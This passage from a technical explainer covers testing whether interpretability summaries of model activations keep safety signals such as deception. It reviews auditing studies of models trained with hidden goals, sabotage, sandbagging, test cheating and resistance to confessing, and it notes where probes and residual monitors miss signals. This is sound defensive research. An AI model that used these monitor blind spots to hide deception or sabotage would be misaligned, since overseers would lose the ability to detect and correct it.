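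Failing to find a collision is weak evidence that none exists. Only a proof that the original state can be recovered from the summary would rule out collisions.

### 2. Fit equally strong readouts to the activations and the summary

The two readouts need the same training examples and the same amount of tuning. Even if both are linear, the comparison can be unfair, because a readout learns 4,096 weights from an activation but only 100 from a summary of 100 numbers. With few examples, the activation readout may overfit, which would make the summary look better than it is. Plotting both scores against the number of training examples helps reveal this. The pooling method must also match, as the comparison by Kantamneni and colleagues showed.

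If the readout does much better on the activations than on the summary, the summary has either lost the information or put it in a form that this readout can't use. A more flexible readout, such as a small neural network, may recover it from the summary. If that also fails, the information is probably gone, although only a collision pair would prove it.

Equal scores mean the summary keeps the information this kind of readout can use, at least on similar data. If both scores are close to chance, the comparison is uninformative because there may have been no signal to lose.

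### 3. Fit a readout to the residual

Unlike a sparse autoencoder, many summaries have no decoder to rebuild the activation. For these, the analyst can fit a regression that predicts the activation from the summary, then subtract the prediction from the activation to get the residual. Residuals are often small, so it helps to rescale them before training on them, because a penalty on large weights could otherwise hide a weak but clean signal.

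A signal can appear in the residual even when the summary also preserves it. Suppose one coordinate is +1 for harmful requests and −1 for harmless ones, and the reconstruction shrinks these values to +0.6 and −0.6, leaving +0.4 and −0.4 in the residual. A readout can detect harm perfectly from either part, so testing the residual is useful mainly when a readout on the summary has already failed.

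A readout fitted to the residual alone can also miss harm information that the residual contains. If the reconstruction contains a large, unrelated variation n and the residual contains the harm coordinate minus n, neither reveals much alone, but their sum is the harm coordinate. A readout fitted to both parts together would detect it.

### 4. Put the rebuilt state back into the network

Splicing tests whether the model uses what the summary left out. The analyst should measure the safety behaviour itself, because average loss can hide a serious change. If one test text in 1,000 contains a harmful request and splicing raises loss on those texts by 2 bits per token, the average rises by only 0.002 bits, even though the model may have stopped refusing.

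If the behaviour changes, the model may have needed the missing part, or it may be sensitive to any disturbance of that size. A fair comparison is to move the activation the same distance towards another real activation. If the behaviour stays the same, the model didn't need the missing part at that point in these tests. It may have got the information another way, such as by attending to earlier tokens that the analyst left unchanged.

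An analyst can't rebuild a unique state from a list of eigenvalues or a similarity score, but can splice in a different state with the same summary, as in the first test.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, writing in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, did something similar with descriptions in words. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number but told it in the system prompt that even numbers earned a reward. The model almost always gave an even number. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in descriptions of one token's activation, converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activation at that token. The model gave odd numbers much more often than it did after a random change. This shows that the descriptions captured something the model used, but not that they captured everything.

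### A certificate for spliced models

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, turned splicing into a formal guarantee for sparse autoencoders. With unlimited test text, their bound on the original model's expected loss is

original loss ≤ spliced loss + gap + Δη.

The gap is the average absolute difference in loss caused by splicing. η is the share of test sequences that need a feature absent from an earlier calibration sample, and Δ is the largest possible difference in loss. The bound includes extra terms for sampling error when test text is limited. A dictionary passes if the bound is lower than the loss of a model that gives every token the same probability.

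For Llama-3-8B, that threshold is 16.97 bits, and the model's actual loss is 5.29. The results depended strongly on the layer:

| Layer | Loss after splicing (bits) | Same most likely next token | Bound with unlimited test text (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.7 | 0.8% | 26.3 |
| 8 | 15.2 | 0.0% | 25.2 |
| 12 | 12.1 | 14.7% | 19.3 |
| 16 | 10.7 | 18.1% | 17.05 |
| 20 | 8.7 | 36.2% | 12.5 |
| 24 | 7.9 | 46.6% | 10.7 |
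| 28 | 7.8 | 49.6% | 10.5 |
| 30 | 6.2 | 67.0% | 7.2 |

The dictionaries for the first four layers fail no matter how much test text is available. But the layer 16 dictionary fails by less than 0.1 bits, and the features absent from its calibration sample add about 0.9 bits to its bound, so more calibration data might be enough for it to pass.

The standard for passing is low, since layer 20 passes even though splicing changes the model's most likely next token almost two-thirds of the time. The tests also used 32-token pieces of web text, so a certificate provides no assurance about refusals or deception. The very poor results in early layers may be partly due to the test, which kept a fixed number of features even in dictionaries that may not have been trained that way.

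Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal also tracked the errors through the network. Errors introduced in early layers grew rapidly as later layers processed them, while those introduced in layers 24 to 30 started smaller and grew little. The size of a residual is therefore a poor guide to its effect unless the analyst also considers its layer. The layer mattered much less in GPT-2 Small.

### 5. Plant a signal and vary it

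A planted signal gives the analyst a known answer to look for. Adding a chosen direction to saved activations tests only the summary and its readout, while training a model to misbehave tests the whole audit, including whether the auditor's prompts bring out the behaviour.

The analyst should vary the signal's strength, how many texts contain it, and where in a text it occurs. A single detection rate would hide, for example, that a mean-pooled probe misses brief signals in long texts.

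If a readout detects a planted signal in the activations but not in the summary, the summary probably removed it. If every method fails to detect the signal, the analyst should first check whether it changes the model's behaviour. A method that detects the planted signal has been shown to work only on similar signals.

A method that finds every signal in a test may still miss some in later use. If it misses a fraction p of signals, its chance of finding all of them in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 300 trials, this chance is 5% when p is about 1%, so a perfect result rules out only miss rates above about 1%, at the 95% confidence level. In general, the upper limit is roughly 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. Ruling out a miss rate above one in a million would take about three million trials. The trials must be independent, so 300 rewordings of the same prompt don't count as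 300 trials.

Tools that learn to interpret activations need retesting after each round of training. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) fine-tuned models to use a hidden word, such as "leaf" or "moon", without disclosing it. It found that an activation oracle trained on one of these models recovered that model's word less reliably than other oracles did.

### 6. Repeat the tests on unfamiliar data, with controls

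A summary can seem harmless on familiar data but lose information that matters on new data, as sparse reconstructions did in Smith and colleagues' work on harmful intent. A loss that appears only on new data suggests that the summary kept cues specific to the old dataset and dropped more general ones. Scores that don't drop on several new datasets are stronger evidence that the summary kept the signal, but they still don't cover every kind of prompt.

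Controls help show what produced a score. A readout trained on randomly shuffled labels should score about 0.5, and if it regularly scores higher, the test probably has a mistake. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing the effect of removing a component with that of removing random components of the same size. They also recommend using baselines such as random directions and principal components, and repeating the analysis with different random seeds and paraphrased inputs. If a random dictionary does as well as a trained one, the score doesn't depend on what the dictionary learned.

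As a control in their splicing experiments, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal kept the number and strength of active features the same but used one fixed shuffle to assign the strengths to the wrong features. The gap in loss grew substantially in all three models they tested. The reconstruction therefore depended on the features' identities, though a dictionary nobody could interpret might show the same effect.

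### Can the benchmarks rank dictionaries?

SAEBench is a standard set of tests for comparing sparse autoencoders. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) checked whether SAEBench scores stay the same when the random seed changes, improve as an autoencoder trains, and agree with the autoencoder's true quality. The last check used artificial activations built from 16,384 known features.

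Spurious correlation removal was one of two tests that did badly. It trains a classifier on biased data, such as data where all the doctors are male, then removes the features linked to the unwanted cue, in this case gender, and measures how much the bias falls. Chanin included a perfect dictionary, built from the true features, but the test ranked it below 11 of 35 trained dictionaries. When the test removed 500 features instead of the usual ten, better dictionaries tended to score worse.

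Targeted probe perturbation removes the features that matter most to one classifier and checks whether related classifiers keep working. With 50 features removed, the average score was 0.094. The scores of two dictionaries had to differ by at least 0.083 for a comparison of single runs to be reliable, so most real differences would be too small to detect.

The most reliable test used probes on the 113 datasets collected by Kantamneni and colleagues, where a difference of 0.008 in accuracy was enough to tell dictionaries apart. Even so, it did not reliably separate variants of the same design. Probe accuracy can also be nearly perfect when a dictionary recovers the features rather poorly. In one version of the probing test on artificial data, accuracy was above 99% for almost every trained dictionary, although their average similarity to the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

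Chanin's artificial activations are sums of known directions, matching the assumption behind sparse autoencoders that real activations are sums of directions. A test that fails under these favourable conditions is hard to trust on a real model, but passing doesn't guarantee that it will work there.

### An invented audit

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a sparse dictionary preserves information about deception. The auditor has 600 labelled test answers, half of them deceptive, and trains linear readouts on three inputs. The numbers in this example are invented.

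| Input | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Original activations | 0.95 |
| Dictionary's reconstruction | 0.62 |
| Residual | 0.94 |

With 600 answers, the 95% ranges are roughly 0.93 to 0.97 for the activations and 0.58 to 0.66 for the reconstruction, so the gap is too large to be chance. The difference between 0.95 and 0.94 could easily be chance. If the scores in each class follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 1% of honest answers would catch about 50% of deceptive ones with the activations and about 3% with the reconstruction.

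The most likely explanation is that the dictionary left most of the usable signal in the residual. The auditor should rule out several alternatives before accepting it:

- The reconstruction may contain the signal in a nonlinear form. If a small neural network trained on it scored 0.93, the linear readout would be at fault.
- The readouts may be detecting something other than deception. If deceptive answers are longer, a dictionary that ignores length would score badly for a harmless reason. Comparing answers of similar length would test this.
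- The model may not use the signal. If splicing in the reconstruction leaves the rate of deceptive answers unchanged, the residual may contain only a trace of earlier processing. That trace could still be useful to a monitor.

Other combinations of scores would lead to different conclusions:

| Activations | Reconstruction | Residual | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.93 | Both parts contain the signal, so little is lost |
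| 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.60 | The signal depends on both parts together |
| 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.55 | The signal is absent, or the readout can't use it |
| 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.61 | The dictionary made the signal easier to read |

In the original case, the simplest repair is to monitor the activations directly. The auditor could keep the dictionary for investigating flagged answers.

### Audits of models with planted behaviours

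Auditing exercises apply the planting test to whole investigations. In Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), an AI agent had to discover a hidden goal that researchers had trained into a model. It succeeded in 13% of runs, and combining the findings of many parallel runs raised the success rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to its success. Anthropic had used this exercise to develop the agent, so the agent may do worse on a new model.

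*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared tools on 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret preference for Russia's interests. An agent could chat with each model and use one other tool, then make ten guesses. With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the model. It used another language model to write many text openings for the audited model to continue.

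Tools that use the model's internals were less consistent. They raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents about the behaviour and then given the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. With the stronger kind, they lowered it by 3.5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens, which scores vocabulary tokens directly from a middle layer's activations, gave little benefit on any type of model.

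There were exceptions. For one model that opposed AI regulation, successful runs rose from 1 of 16 to 8 with sparse features, 14 with activation oracles, and 15 with two tools that needed no access to the model's internals. But none of the internal tools helped with models that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. The sparse features, logit lens and oracles used activations from 50 generic prompts, which may never have triggered this behaviour.

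An audit can fail even when the summary kept the signal. In one case, the hidden behaviour was cheating on programming tests. The sparse features pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigating agent asked generic coding questions and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. Testing the summary separately, with readouts and splicing, would help show whether the summary or the investigator failed.

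Another problem is that an auditor might learn just as much by asking the model. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Pando*. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions from ten facts about, for example, a car. Each model followed a hidden rule that used up to four of those facts. Some models explained their rule truthfully, some gave no explanation and some gave a false one. An agent saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others.

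When the explanations were truthful, reading them worked at least as well as any internal tool. Otherwise, the best tools used gradients to estimate how much a small change to each fact would affect the decision. They raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders, circuit tracing and the logit lens gave no reliable benefit, apparently because their outputs mostly reflected which facts were in the prompt rather than which ones determined the decision.

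Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on what any tool can add. If I is the extra information, in nats, that the tool's output gives about the decision once the auditor has seen the examples and explanation, then

greatest possible gain in accuracy ≤ √(I/2).

If I is zero, the tool can't help. A gain of five percentage points requires I to be at least 0.005 nats. Meeting that minimum doesn't guarantee the gain, because the agent may fail to use the information the tool supplies.

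How researchers plant a behaviour also affects which tools find it. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, tested 80 of the *Pando* models and found that training had damaged their general chat ability and made their written reasoning less natural. When they planted the same rules again with a gentler method, the logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities recovered most. Its poor results in *Pando* may therefore partly reflect damaged test models, but other effects of retraining could also explain the correlation.

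Wang and colleagues recommend averaging a planted model's weights with the original's:

W = (1 − q)W₀ + qW₁,

where W₀ is the original model, W₁ is the model with the planted behaviour, and q is between 0 and 1. This makes the planted model more realistic, and it also gives auditors a convenient way to vary the behaviour's strength. But realistic training doesn't settle whether a planted behaviour resembles one that arises naturally. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) measures how much a tool improves predictions over having no tool, and notes that gains on planted behaviours may not carry over to natural ones.

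Exercises also need harmless models to measure false alarms. In Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues' *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), a human and an automated agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two benign ones. The saboteurs weren't trained to conceal their behaviour. With so few models, the result is also compatible with a false alarm rate of up to 78% and a miss rate of up to 63%, by the same calculation as the rule of three. In a harder exercise, from Taylor, Black and colleagues' *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), the auditors initially classified only one of five models correctly and flagged all three benign ones.

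### Signals nobody has labelled

The main limit of these methods is that most need a signal someone can label or plant. The readout tests need examples of deception to check whether a summary preserves it, and a planting test covers only dangers someone has thought of.

In a collision search, the analyst looks for states that have the same summary but lead to very different outputs, and doesn't need to know what the difference represents. This could reveal an unexpected blind spot, but most of the pairs would probably differ in harmless ways, such as the topic or wording of the answer, so someone would have to sort through them. The search would also miss a hidden plan that hasn't yet affected the outputs being measured, or a backdoor whose trigger isn't in the collection of texts.

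The residual can also be monitored for unusual values. Suppose its squared length averages 100 on ordinary text, with a standard deviation of 10. A missing feature of strength 3, at right angles to the usual residual, adds 9. If the squared lengths follow a bell curve, a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary text would catch about 8% of cases with this feature. A feature of strength 6 adds 36, and the same threshold would catch it about 90% of the time. Since much of a residual's length can be predicted from the activation, comparing the actual length with the predicted one might make weaker features easier to detect.

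But an unusual residual could just as easily come from a rare language or a strange file format. The monitor would also miss a danger that the dictionary represents well, or one so common that its residual looks ordinary. The squared length is itself a summary that ignores direction, so a dangerous feature could replace a harmless one of equal strength without changing that length.

Sparse dictionaries may still help auditors decide what to look for. Nanda reports that they worked well for forming hypotheses about unexpected behaviour. An auditor could use a dictionary to find a candidate concept, collect labelled examples of it, and run the readout tests on the original activations.

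This is possible only if someone has kept those activations or can recompute them. For a model with 4,096 numbers per token, storing one layer at two bytes per number takes about 8 MB for a 1,000-token text. Keeping even a random sample would let auditors check old conversations for a danger nobody had identified at the time.
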